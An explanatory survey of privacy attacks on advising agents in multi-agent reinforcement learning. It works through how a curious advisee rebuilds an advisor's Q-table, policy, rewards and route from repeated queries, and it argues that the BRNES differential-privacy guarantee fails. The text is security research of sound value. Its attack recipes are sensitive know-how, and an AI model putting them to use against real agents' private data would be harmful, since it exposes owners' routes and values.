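# Inference attacks on advisors in multi-agent learning: recovering private values and policies through repeated queries

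## What passes between agents when one advises another, and what in it is private?

An inference attack on an advisor is an attempt to work out an artificial agent's private information from the advice it gives to other agents. The setting is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs or robots share an environment and learn by trial and error. Learning this way takes many attempts, so researchers let agents ask one another for help. The advisor is the agent that answers, the advisee is the one that asks, and a query is one request for advice about one situation.

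Early work on advising assumed that all the agents were cooperative. Hossain, La and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *BRNES*. An attacker can join as an ordinary advisee, query an advisor repeatedly, and infer from the answers what the advisor values and where it is likely to go.

### Learning in a grid world

In a survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning, Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) introduce the subject with a robot that has to reach a target cell in a grid where some cells hold obstacles. The robot's state is the situation it observes, which here is the cell it stands in. At each step it takes an action by moving up, down, left or right. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and the robot tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state.

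In their simulations, Hossain and colleagues gave 10 points for reaching the goal, −1.5 for hitting an obstacle and −0.5 for bumping into the edge of the grid. They set the discount factor, γ, which makes later rewards count for less, to 0.8. Suppose that an ordinary step earns nothing and that the obstacles stay put. Then reaching the goal on the next move counts as 10 points, on the move after that as 8, and on the third move as 6.4.

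A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. A small agent stores these estimates in a Q-table, with one row per state and one column per action. The usual way to fill the table is Q-learning. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, the agent makes this correction:

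Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between the agent's new estimate and its old one, and the learning rate α (0.1 in the same simulations) sets the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate. If every entry in the table starts at zero, the robot's first step into the goal raises the entry for that move from 0 to 0.1 × 10 = 1. When the robot later reaches the neighbouring cell from one cell further back, the entry for that earlier move rises to 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08. The goal's reward spreads to earlier moves in small steps like these, so training takes hundreds or thousands of episodes (runs from start to finish). The robot usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring.

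After long training, the row for a cell in the top row of the grid, two moves to the left of the goal, looks like this:

| Action | Right | Up | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 8 | 5.9 | 5.12 | 5.12 |

Moving right leads to the goal in two moves, so its entry is 8. Moving up hits the edge, which brings a penalty of half a point and leaves the robot where it was, so the entry is −0.5 + 0.8 × 8 = 5.9. The other two moves each take the robot one cell further from the goal. In environments too large for a table, deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead, which computes the Q-values on demand.

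### How one agent advises another

*Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (da Silva, Glatt and Costa, 2017) presents a protocol for agents that are all still learning, and much later work builds on it. Any agent may advise in one moment and ask for advice in the next.

An agent that enters a state first decides whether to ask. It counts how often it has visited that state, n, and asks with probability

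P_ask = (1 + v_a)^(−√n)

where v_a is a constant that the designer picks. With v_a = 0.5, the value in their robot-soccer experiments, the agent always asks about a state it has never visited, asks 44% of the time after four visits, and hardly ever (under 2%) after a hundred. If it does ask, it broadcasts the state to every agent within reach.

Each agent that receives the request looks up the same state in its own records and answers with probability

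P_give = 1 − (1 + v_g)^(−√n · I)

Here n is the advisor's own visit count, and I is the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values in that state, which measures how much the choice of action matters. With v_g = 1.5, an advisor with four visits and a gap of 0.1 answers about one request in six, while one with a hundred visits and a gap of 1 answers almost every time. The answer is the action the advisor would take itself. The advisee follows the majority if it receives several answers and continues learning alone if it receives none.

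Two communication budgets cap how many times an agent may receive advice and how many times it may give it. Da Silva and colleagues set both to 1,000 for 5,000 training episodes, and their agents finished with most of the budget unused. Each agent could also ask about a given state only once per episode.

*Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) merges the two budgets into one, because a wireless sensor drains the same battery whether it asks or answers. It also makes agents ask and answer less readily as the budget runs down. Visit counts are useless when there are too many states to count, so deep reinforcement learning adopted a measure of novelty instead, which *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) describes. The agent trains one neural network to imitate another, and a large error in some state indicates that the state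 is unfamiliar. The basic scheme has lasted, and *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still introduces advising through the two formulas above, with a network supplying the Q-values.

All these limits exist to save bandwidth, battery or a human teacher's patience, and they make poor privacy controls. The advisee's own code enforces the asking probability, the asking budget and the once-per-episode rule, so an attacker who writes that code can remove them. The advisor controls the giving probability and the giving budget. The giving probability is a weak barrier because it comes close to 1 in states that the advisor has visited often and where the choice of action matters. The giving budget can be large. In the experiments of Hossain and colleagues, each advisor could give 10,000 answers and the medium-sized grid had 100 cells,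 so if a state is just a cell, an advisor could answer 100 times for each one.

### Why agents began to share Q-values

An advised action tells the advisee what to do for one step. It does not change the advisee's Q-table directly, so the advisee still has to try the action, often many times, before its own estimates reflect the advice. Zhu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning under Budget Constraint*, argued that this is a particular problem in a team, where the other agents' behaviour also keeps changing. In their scheme, the advisor sends its best action and that action's Q-value, which the advisee writes directly into its own table. The advisee can then reuse the value when it returns to the same state, even after the budget has run out.

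In the main test, four predators learned to corner a prey in a grid, over 10,000 episodes and 100 repetitions. One variant kept the 2017 rules for asking and answering but sent Q-values instead of actions, to separate the effect of the advice's content from that of its timing. With unlimited budgets, this variant caught the prey significantly faster than action advising did, but used far more messages. The full scheme, with its stricter rule about when to answer, did as well or slightly better while sharing only about 2,000 Q-values per predator. In a smaller game, where two agents had to cover two landmarks and each had a budget of 1,500, both action advising and the simple Q-value variant did worse than no communication at all. The case for sharing Q-values is therefore good, but the benefit depends on when agents share them. It also assumes that the agents have the same or very similar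 reward functions, because otherwise one agent's Q-values are of little use to another.

Ye and colleagues went further and made the whole row of Q-values the unit of advice, as did Hossain and colleagues. This is convenient for the advisee, which can adjust a row before using it, but it discloses much more about the advisor. For the cell in the table above, an advisor giving action advice sends "right", one choice out of four, which carries at most two bits of information. An advisor giving Q-value advice sends 8, 5.9, 5.12 and 5.12. Someone who knows that the goal is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.8 can work out from these values that the goal is two moves away and that there is a penalty of exactly half a point above. The values also show how strongly the advisor prefers one action to another, which a bare recommendation does not.

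Actions leak too, only more slowly. An advisee that collects the recommended action for every state ends up with a copy of the policy.

### What an advisor may have to hide

The Q-values are the obvious target because much of the other private information can be derived from them. The largest entry in each row of the Q-table gives the agent's policy, at least once the agent has finished exploring. The reward function is harder to infer, but the owner may care about it most because it records how they trade speed against risk or expense. Hossain and colleagues list rewards among the things an attacker could infer, but their threat model assumes the attacker already has the reward function and lacks only the advisor's current state. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the rewards a particular advisor has collected as the secret. If agents from different owners have different reward functions,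 the function itself is also secret.

The advisor's position and route are less obviously exposed, because an answer about a cell does not include the advisor's own location. But its Q-values can still reflect where it has been. Entries for places it has never visited may still hold their starting values, while entries along routes it uses often have settled. Once an observer has seen the advisor in one place, the observer can use its policy to predict its next moves. The advisor also answers more readily about states it has visited often, so even a refusal carries some information about where it has been, and adding noise to the Q-values does not prevent this.

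The last item is the experience the advisor learned from, meaning the record of states, actions and rewards behind the table. Exposing this record matters little in a toy grid, but in the medical applications that Lei and colleagues describe, where a system learns to set doses from real-time health data, it would reveal information about patients.

For a case closer to robotics, suppose that delivery vans from rival firms exchange driving advice at junctions. If one van asks another about every junction on the map, it learns which turn the other prefers at each. Anyone who has those answers and sees the other van leave its depot can predict its route. A thief could wait along that route, and a competitor could infer which customers the van serves. The published evidence does not yet cover real roads. Hossain and colleagues argue that movement data can expose users' preferences and an agent's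 next actions, and they name the car industry as a field at risk, but their experiments used grids of at most 30 by 30 cells with 20 agents.

### Three adversaries

The main attacker in this subject is the curious advisee, which takes part in the protocol, chooses which states to ask about, and receives answers that the advisor meant it to have. Encrypting the messages does not stop this attacker, because it is the intended recipient and holds the key. Checks on who deserves advice may not help much either. In the scheme of Zhu and colleagues, an advisor answers only if it has more experience than the advisee in the state concerned, but the advisee reports its own experience, so an attacker can claim to have none.

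An eavesdropper reads messages between other agents but can't choose the queries, so it has to wait for someone to ask about the state it wants. Its advantages are that it may overhear many conversations at once and that it sees the requests as well as the answers. A request for advice contains the advisee's current state, which in a grid world reveals the advisee's position. Lei and colleagues count network links among the points of attack in reinforcement learning, and encrypting those links does help against an eavesdropper.

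A false advisor sends bad advice to harm the advisee. It might assign a high Q-value to a move that leads away from the goal. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a car that misleads another during a lane change and causes a crash. The bad advice damages what the agent that asked for it learns, so the remedy is for that agent to use advice cautiously. In Hossain and colleagues' method, advisees give their own estimate a weight of 85% and the advice they receive a weight of 15%.

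The three are easy to confuse because a system open to one is often open to the others. Da Silva and colleagues set the matter aside, noting that self-interested agents would need trust mechanisms beyond the scope of their work.

### Differential privacy

If the curious advisee is entitled to an answer, the advisor can protect itself only by refusing or by making the answer less exact. Differential privacy is a way of doing the second with random noise, and of stating how much protection the noise buys. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a private input x into an answer. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible answers,

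Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Any answer is therefore almost as likely to come from one input as from the other. The number ε, called the privacy budget, bounds the leak, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. It is unrelated to the communication budgets above. The two probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5. An attacker who began by thinking x and x′ equally likely can be at most 73% sure of the right one after a single answer at ε = 1, though further answers add to the leak. The bound holds even against an attacker with a great deal of outside knowledge. *More Than Privacy* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard hard case, an adversary who already has every record in a dataset but one.

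How much noise this takes depends on the sensitivity of the exact answer f, which is the most that f can change between neighbouring inputs:

Δf = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in all the numbers of the answer. The Laplace mechanism then adds to each number an independent draw from a Laplace distribution with scale b = Δf/ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Boston University's *Introduction to Differential Privacy* gives its variance as 2b².

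Ye and colleagues calculate the sensitivity of the Q-values for search-and-rescue robots that earn 10 for finding a victim and −5 for hitting an obstacle. They multiply the difference of 15 by a learning rate of 0.2 to get 3. At ε = 1 the noise has scale 3 and a standard deviation of about 4.2. In the row in the table above, "right" leads "up" by 2.1, and noise of that size would put "up" ahead in about one answer out of three. At ε = 0.1 the noise is ten times larger and the advice is close to worthless.

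The sensitivity figure of 3 may be too low. It is the most that a different reward can change one entry in a single update, but a trained table is the sum of many updates. Ye and colleagues call it an approximation, since the exact value depends on Q-values that exist only after learning ends. An underestimate would weaken the privacy guarantee. If the true sensitivity were 15, noise of scale 3 would give ε = 5 instead of the advertised ε = 1.

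In classic differential privacy, a trusted curator collects everyone's data and adds noise before publishing. Agents that advise each other directly have no such curator, so Hossain and colleagues use local differential privacy, in which the owner of the data adds the noise before sharing it. According to OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a guide from an open-source privacy project, this also protects data intercepted in transit, so it offers some defence against eavesdroppers. Local noise reduces accuracy, however, because the local definition treats any two possible inputs as neighbours, however far apart. If a Q-value can lie anywhere between −5 and 10, its sensitivity is the full 15, and the Laplace mechanism at ε = 1 needs noise with a standard deviation of about 21 to protect it.

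ε has no meaning until the definition specifies which inputs are neighbouring. OpenDP illustrates this with a dataset of taxi trips. If neighbouring datasets differ in all of one person's trips, the guarantee hides whether that person took taxis at all. A guarantee based on datasets that differ in a single trip hides only that trip, and the output may still reveal roughly how many trips the person took. When a person can take up to ten trips, this weaker guarantee needs a tenth of the noise at the same ε. NIST, the US standards body, calls it *event-level privacy* and defines it by neighbouring databases that differ in one event, such as a single transaction. The definition comes from *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

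An advisor's designer faces the same choice with less precedent. Neighbours could be two training histories that differ in one step, which would hide a single move, or in one episode, which would hide a whole journey. They could also be two reward functions, or two values of the same Q-table entry. Hossain and colleagues chose the Q-values of one state as the protected input. Ye and colleagues chose two similar states, for instance two views of a room that differ in one cell. That choice suits their purpose, which was to speed up learning by letting agents reuse advice from similar situations. But a guarantee about similar states does not cover the advisor's reward function or its route, however small ε is.

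## How does an attacker rebuild an advisor's values from its answers?

The attack is easiest to follow when the advisor adds no noise. Hossain and colleagues describe a curious advisee that queries an advisor about every state and action until it has the whole Q-table, then works out the advisor's other private information from the table.

This attacker starts with the list of states, the available actions, the rewards and the position of the goal, but not the advisor's current state. Hossain and colleagues use one symbol for both the reward function and the set of possible reward values, so it is unclear which of these the attacker has. If it has only the values, it knows that some move in the grid earns 10 points and that others lose 1.5, but it still has to find out which moves those are.

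If the attacker has the full reward function, the attack reveals less than it seems to. The agents in BRNES are interchangeable and learn the same task, so the attacker could train its own agent and get roughly the same Q-table without querying any advisor. From its queries, the attacker would then learn only what is specific to this advisor, such as which parts of the grid it has explored. The attack is more serious when the advisor's rewards are private.

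### From answers to a route

A request for advice is only a message that names a state, so the attacker can ask about a cell without visiting it. An honest BRNES advisee asks about the cell it stands in and contacts only the advisors in a zone around that cell. But the advisee's own code computes the zone, and the published algorithm never has the advisor check where a request came from, so the attacker can ask about every cell in turn.

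Each answer is a complete row of the Q-table, so one query per state is enough to rebuild the table. For the grids in the BRNES experiments, that means 25 queries for the smallest, 100 for the medium one and 900 for the largest. The attacker then recovers the policy by picking the action with the largest value in each row. To predict the advisor's route, it starts at the advisor's current cell and follows these actions from cell to cell until it reaches the goal.

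The Q-table does not contain the starting cell, so the attacker has to find it another way. It may be able to see the advisor, or it can wait until the advisor asks for advice and so reveals its own state. It can also ask about one cell repeatedly. Q-learning changes only the row of the state that the agent has just left, so if the answer changes, the advisor has probably just passed through that cell. This works only while the advisor is still learning, since a settled table stops changing.

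Even with a perfect copy of the table, an attacker cannot predict every move. The exploration probability in the BRNES experiments was 0.08, which normally means that an agent makes a random move 8% of the time. One random move in four is the best one, so the attacker would predict 94% of single moves correctly, but a whole route of eight moves only 61% of the time.

### Recovering the rewards

The Q-table also gives away the rewards, provided that learning has converged and the attacker knows where each action leads. Once the values have settled, the bracketed correction in the Q-learning rule is zero on average. If each action always has the same result, it follows that

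r = Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The reward for a move is the value of making it minus the discounted value of the state it leads to. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) uses this relation, the Bellman optimality equation, to derive rewards from an expert's behaviour.

In a simple example, a corridor has three cells, A, B and C, with the goal to the right of C. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the episode. An ordinary step earns nothing, bumping into the wall to the left of A loses half a point, and γ is 0.8. The attacker asks about each cell once, receives the two Q-values in that cell's row, and calculates the rewards itself.

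| Cell | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.62 | 6.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 5.12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6.4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

"Right" has the larger value in every row, so the policy is to go right. The attacker finds the rewards by working backwards from the goal. The episode ends at the goal, so the value of moving right from C is the goal's reward, 10. Moving right from B leads to C, whose best value is 10, so the reward for that step is 8 − 0.8 × 10 = 0. The reward for moving from A to B is 6.4 − 0.8 × 8 = 0. Moving left from A leaves the advisor in A, whose best value is 6.4, so the reward is 4.62 − 0.8 × 6.4 = −0.5, which shows the attacker that there is a wall to the left of A.

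The attacker has learned the policy and all six rewards from three answers. It did not need to know the discount factor in advance. If it knows that ordinary steps earn no reward, it can calculate the factor as the ratio between neighbouring values (8 to 10, or 6.4 to 8), which is 0.8.

The same method works in many environments besides corridors. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that when the transitions are known, exact Q-values determine the expected reward of every action in every state, but not how the reward depends on a random outcome. Suppose the floor at C is slippery, and a move to the right reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leaves the robot in place. An advisor that earns 10 points for arriving and nothing for slipping has the same Q-values as one that earns 5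 points either way.

The difference doesn't affect predictions of what the advisor does on this floor. But if someone dries the floor, the first advisor earns 10 for the move and the second earns 5, and the attacker cannot tell from the old Q-values which advisor it is querying. Skalse and colleagues showed that the inferred reward can be wrong by any amount for the moves whose results have changed. So the attacker learns more about the advisor's behaviour in the present environment than about its behaviour elsewhere.

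Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, uses the same subtraction with neural networks. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) subtracts the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value at each recorded step, then trains a network on the results. The method has to estimate the Q-values first, but an attacker can skip that step if the advisor gives Q-values as advice.

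### What actions alone give away

An advisor that recommends only actions would answer "right" three times in the corridor, and the attacker could still predict the route as well as before.

Action advice does not reveal the size of the numbers. Suppose the advisor's owner privately deducts 2 points for the step from A to B, perhaps because of a toll gate. Under Q-value advice, the entry for that step drops from 6.4 to 4.4, and the subtraction reveals the penalty. Under action advice, the answers stay the same for any penalty below 8.9 points, because the alternative is to stay in A and bump into the wall forever, which is worth −2.5.

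Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that a full list of the optimal actions narrows the rewards down only to the set of reward functions that make those actions optimal. This set is usually large. For instance, doubling every reward leaves the optimal actions unchanged.

The attacker can still look for a reward function that fits. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) tests an observer who computes a reward function from how often an agent takes each action in each state. An attacker with a copied policy could get these frequencies by running the copy in a simulator. The test is whether a new agent trained on the inferred rewards earns high rewards under the true reward function. This test suits someone who wants to imitate the advisor, but a reward function can pass it and still miss the toll.

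To infer rewards from actions, an attacker must also make an assumption about how the advisor chooses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments in which getting this assumption wrong led to large errors in the inferred reward.

An advisor that picks its answers at random, with better actions more likely, reveals more about its values than one that always names its best action. Under the common "softmax" rule, the odds between two actions are e^(β·d), where d is the difference between their Q-values and β is a constant that sets how strongly the advisor favours the better one. In cell B the difference is 2.88, so with β = 1 the advisor recommends "right" about 18 times as often as "left". An attacker that asks about B often enough can estimate these odds and take their logarithm to recover the difference of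 2.88.

That gives the attacker the gaps between the Q-values in a state but not their level. Skalse and colleagues proved that, apart from the effect of random outcomes, the only thing still hidden is a bonus added when the agent enters a state and subtracted, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the observer can remove this uncertainty with an "anchor action", an action whose reward it already knows. An attacker that knows the reward for an ordinary step has such an action in most cells.

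Zhu and colleagues' scheme falls in between, sending the best action together with its Q-value. In the corridor it would send "right" with Q-values of 6.4, 8 and 10. An attacker could use these values to work out the rewards along the route, including the toll, but not the penalty at the wall.

### What slows the attack

This arithmetic assumes settled values, but agents in these schemes advise one another while still learning. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry for moving right from C is 1 after the advisor's first arrival at the goal. If every other entry is still 0, the attacker's subtraction would give a goal reward of 1 and a nonexistent penalty of 0.8 for the step from B to C. The entry at C takes 44 arrivals to come within 0.1 of its final value. Once every Q-value is within 0.1 of its settled value, the error in a recovered reward is tolerable, at most 0.18.

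Some Q-tables never fully converge. *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2011) cites the standard result that Q-learning estimates reach the true values if the agent gradually reduces its learning rate. Hossain and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.1, and their obstacles moved at every step, so their Q-values probably kept fluctuating. The other agents' changing behaviour has a similar effect.

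An attacker can use these changes to infer the reward. Suppose it queries C just before and just after the advisor first reaches the goal, and sees the entry for "right" rise from 0 to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the full correction was 10. Because the entry started at 0 and nothing follows the goal, the reward is also 10. The attacker does not need a converged table, but it must know the learning rate, and exactly one update must occur between its two queries.

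Refusals only partly protect the advisor. A BRNES advisor answers only if it has visited the state more often than the advisee, but an attacker acting as the advisee can presumably understate its own visits. In the protocol of da Silva and colleagues, the advisor refuses at random and its budget shrinks only when it answers, so the attacker can ask again. If the advisor answers one request in six, the attacker needs six tries on average. The advisor withholds every answer about states it has never visited. This leaves gaps in the attacker's map of the rewards but has little effect on its predictions of the advisor's routes, because the advisor seldom visits those states.

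The communication budget in BRNES allows enough queries to cover even the largest grid eleven times, so budgets would have to be much tighter to help. The attacker may not need the whole table. If it wants one route, it can ask about the advisor's current cell, work out the next cell from the answer, ask about that one, and so on. On a 30 by 30 grid without detours, this takes at most 58 queries. A budget that small would leave honest advisees very little advice.

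Large state spaces are the most effective obstacle, at least to copying the whole table. In the search-and-rescue example of Ye and colleagues, a robot sees the eight cells around it, each either empty or blocked, so there are only 256 states. Hossain and colleagues formally define the state space as the combination of all the agents' states. With ten agents on 100 cells, this would give up to 10^20 combinations, far too many to store, so the tables in their experiments presumably had one row per cell. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought action advising to agents that use neural networks instead of tables. To copy such an advisor, an attacker has to train an imitation on a sample of its answers. The attacker can still follow a single route if it can predict which state comes next.

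### The BRNES inference experiment

Hossain and colleagues simulated an attacker that repeatedly asked an advisor for advice, and measured how accurately and quickly it could infer the advisor's movement. When the advisor added no noise, the attacker's success rate reached roughly 70% or a little more within 3,000 episodes. They then tested the protection in BRNES, which randomly replaces some of the Q-values in each answer, at several values of ε. The success rate fell as ε fell, and was lowest at ε = 0.1.

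The 70% success rate is hard to judge because the paper does not define success, which could mean predicting the next move, locating the advisor or predicting a whole route. The paper also does not report how often a random guess would succeed. A random guess would be right 25% of the time for the next move and 1% of the time for the advisor's cell on the medium grid.

Even those baselines may be too low, because the attacker knows where the goal is and could guess, without any queries, that the advisor will move towards it. Two of the four moves usually bring the advisor closer, so this guess might be right about half the time. If the 70% refers to single moves, the queries improved on that guess, but the attacker was still well short of the 94% that a perfect copy of the table allows. If it refers to whole routes of about six moves, the attacker did as well as a perfect copy could.

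The number of queries is also missing. Copying a 100-cell table without noise takes 100 queries, and BRNES agents converged in under 200 episodes in a separate test on the medium grid. It is therefore unclear why the attack needed close to 3,000 episodes. The attacker may have followed the ordinary rules about when to ask. A budget of 10,000 answers over 3,000 episodes would allow about three answers per episode, shared among all the agents that ask.

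Hossain and colleagues do not describe an attacker that adapts to the noise, for example by asking the same question many times and combining the answers. This is the most important omission for judging the defence. A follow-up paper, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hossain and La, 2023), assumes that attackers know ε and the noise distribution because both are public. An inference attacker with the same knowledge would probably have done better, so the falling success rate is evidence of protection only against a naive attacker.

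No later work appears to have repeated the test. Hossain and La kept the advising framework but changed the type of noise and studied false advice instead of inference. Hossain's slides *Trustworthy AI/ML in Multi-agent Systems* (December 2023) list an advisor's state, next action, reward, policy and trajectory as things a querying advisee might infer. The published experiment covers only movement, so only the mathematics supports the claim that private rewards can be recovered from an advisor's answers.

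The closest recent result, *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reconstructs what a robot observed and did from its policy gradients, the neural network corrections that robots share when they train together. Once trained, the attack rebuilds a whole trajectory in milliseconds. Light defences that treat each step separately, such as rounding the numbers, left much of the leak in place because the attack exploits the connections between steps. This makes it more plausible that an advisor's movements would also leak in larger systems, but advisors send Q-values or actions rather than gradients, and nobody seems to have tried the equivalent attack on those.

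## Which advising schemes that use differential privacy protect the advisor?

Most advising schemes that use differential privacy add noise to speed up learning or to limit the effect of false advice, and they leave the advisor's values exposed. Noise protects an advisor from a curious advisee only if the advisor adds it before sending the answer. The guarantee must also treat different versions of the secret, such as two sets of Q-values, as neighbouring inputs. BRNES and the follow-up scheme by Hossain and La are designed to meet both conditions, but neither provides the claimed level of protection.

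### Noise in the choice of advisor

*Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning* (2020) is about false advisors. Its scheme adds Laplace noise to the rewards that advisees use to decide which advisors to listen to.

*More Than Privacy*, a survey by Zhu and colleagues, describes how an advisee sends a request to its neighbours and each honest neighbour replies with the action it considers best. The advisee then chooses among the advisors at random, favouring those with a better reward history. The survey describes the exponential mechanism for this step, whereas the abstract of the original paper describes Laplace noise. The exponential mechanism picks an option that has score q with probability proportional to exp(εq / 2Δq), where Δq is the sensitivity of the score.

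If an honest advisor outscores a false one by the full sensitivity, the advisee picks the honest advisor 62% of the time at ε = 1 but only 51% of the time at ε = 0.1. The privacy guarantee limits how much any one agent's presence can affect the others, so a stronger guarantee also limits how much a bad record can count against a false advisor.

None of this protects the advisor. The replies are exact, and the advisee has them before it adds any noise, so a curious advisee can read them all and skip the selection step. The agents stop communicating once the privacy budget runs out, but the selection step is what uses up that budget, so an attacker that skips it would presumably never reach the limit.

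### Noise that the advisee adds

Ye and colleagues write that their scheme for reusing advice about similar states is meant to improve learning "instead of addressing security issues", and the order of its steps confirms this.

In their search-and-rescue example, a robot sees obstacles in two of the eight cells around it and asks for advice about that state. An advisor that has never been in that state may have been in a neighbouring one, with an obstacle in one more cell. It then sends its exact Q-values for the neighbouring state. The advisee notices that the states differ, adds Laplace noise with scale ΔQ/ε to each value, and uses the noisy values to adjust its policy. If the advisor has been in the same state, neither agent adds noise.

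A curious advisee therefore always receives exact Q-values and does not have to add noise to them. The scheme even makes the attack easier, because an advisor with no experience of a state can send the row for a similar state, where it would normally have to refuse. The reply also reveals a state that the advisor has visited, since the advisee needs to know which state the advice is about.

The agents sometimes add noise even when no other agent receives the values. An agent that has already visited a neighbouring state doesn't ask for help. It adds noise to its own Q-values for that state and acts on the result. Ye and colleagues call this "self-advising".

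The formal guarantee is that the noisy advice looks much the same whichever of two neighbouring states it came from. This could help hide the state from an outsider who sees only what the advisee does next, but it hides nothing from the advisee.

Moving the noise to the advisor would be a small change to the code. The noise would blur the differences between similar states, but larger differences would still show.

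### Agents with different actions, and knowledge transfer

*Differential Privacy in Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, 2022) extends advising to agents that do not all have the same actions. In its framework, which also appears in *A novel differentially private advising framework in cloud server environment* (2021), users learn which cloud servers handle their tasks best. For instance, university students can use only the public servers, while staff can also use the private ones. Two agents count as neighbours if their rows of Q-values differ in at most one action. Shen does not treat the actions as private, and uses the noise from differential privacy to make more advice possible.

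Even so, this scheme protects the advisor better than differential advising does. The advisor adds Laplace noise to its own Q-values, uses them to choose an action, and sends only that action. However, the calculation also uses action probabilities without adding noise to them. These seem to come from the advisor's policy, and if they do, the privacy guarantee for the Q-values does not cover them.

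A larger leak occurs before the advisor gives advice, when one agent calculates the distance between the two agents' rows of Q-values to check that the advisor knows more than the advisee. Shen assigns this calculation to the advisee in one passage and to the advisor in another. If the advisee does it, the advisee needs the advisor's Q-values, and the formula adds no noise to them when the two agents have the same actions. If the advisor does it, the advisee must send the advisor its own Q-values.

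The noise is also too small for the stated ε. Shen sets the sensitivity to 1, but the rewards in the experiments are 0 or 2, and Shen proves that each Q-value in this setting converges to the reward. Two neighbouring rows can therefore differ by 2, so a stated ε of 1 is actually 2.

*Multi-agent reinforcement learning via knowledge transfer with differentially private noise* (2022) is less relevant to protecting the advisor. Its method adds noise to the knowledge that one agent passes to another, and weights that knowledge by relevance so that unsuitable knowledge does less damage. Cheng's thesis, *Differential Privacy in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), presents both this method and differential advising as ways to improve learning. It uses noise for privacy in other settings, including a navigation system that hides the locations of vehicles.

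### How BRNES adds noise

Hossain and colleagues designed BRNES with the curious advisee in mind. The advisor adds the noise, using a method called generalised randomised response.

Randomised response began as a way to ask embarrassing questions in surveys. Each person tells the truth with a certain probability and otherwise gives a random answer, so no one can be sure that any single answer is true. The generalised version, for a fixed list of d possible values, reports the true value with probability e^ε / (d + e^ε − 1) and each of the other values with probability 1 / (d + e^ε − 1). The first probability is e^ε times the second, which is the largest ratio that ε-differential privacy allows.

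A BRNES advisor applies this to a row of n Q-values as follows:

1. It checks that it has visited the state more often than the advisee has, and calculates a probability of answering. In the published algorithm, it then answers whenever this probability is above zero, so it never refuses at random.
2. It divides the privacy budget equally, giving ε/n to each Q-value.
3. It keeps each Q-value with probability p = e^(ε/n) / (d + e^(ε/n) − 1). Otherwise it replaces the value with one of the other Q-values in the same row, chosen at random.
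4. It sends the resulting row to the advisee.

With four actions, n and d are both 4. At ε = 1, the advisor keeps each value with probability 0.30 and replaces it with each of the other three with probability 0.23. These are close to the 0.25 expected by chance, so the row is almost completely scrambled. The whole row is unchanged in fewer than 1% of answers. If the advisee takes the action with the highest number and breaks ties at random, it picks the advisor's best action about 29% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. For the advisor to keep each value with probability 0.80, ε would have to be about 10.

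Hossain and colleagues claim a strong privacy guarantee for this noise. They count any two sets of Q-values of the same length as neighbours, so the guarantee should cover every row an advisor could have. In their proof, the probabilities of keeping and replacing a single Q-value differ by a factor of e^(ε/4), and the privacy losses for the four values add up to ε.

### Why the BRNES guarantee fails

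The first step of the proof works only if the list of possible values is fixed independently of the secret. A survey question meets this condition because everyone chooses from the same answers. In BRNES, the list is the advisor's row of Q-values, which is the secret itself. This problem follows from the algorithm as printed, although no published critique appears to have raised it. The algorithm also contradicts the paper's statement that each noisy value depends only on the true value it stands for, because it draws replacements from the rest of the row.

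Consider two advisors, X and Y, that answer a query about the same cell in the top row of the grid, two moves from the goal. Both lose one point for moving down, perhaps because of a toll. X loses half a point for hitting the edge, while Y loses a whole point. Their settled Q-values differ in one place:

| Advisor | Right | Up | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 5.9 | 5.12 | 4.12 |
| Y | 8 | 5.4 | 5.12 | 4.12 |

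Suppose the answer is 5.12, 8, 5.9, 5.9. Y has no 5.9 in its row and could never send it, so the answer must have come from X. Since Y sends this answer with probability zero, no value of ε is large enough to satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

At ε = 1, X's answer contains at least one 5.9 about 68% of the time, and the attacker is then certain. Under a sound guarantee, an attacker starting from even odds could be at most 73% sure after one answer. If the two rows had no values in common, every answer would identify the advisor. That is probably the normal case for trained advisors, because a Q-value results from many small updates and two agents with different histories will seldom reach exactly the same number.

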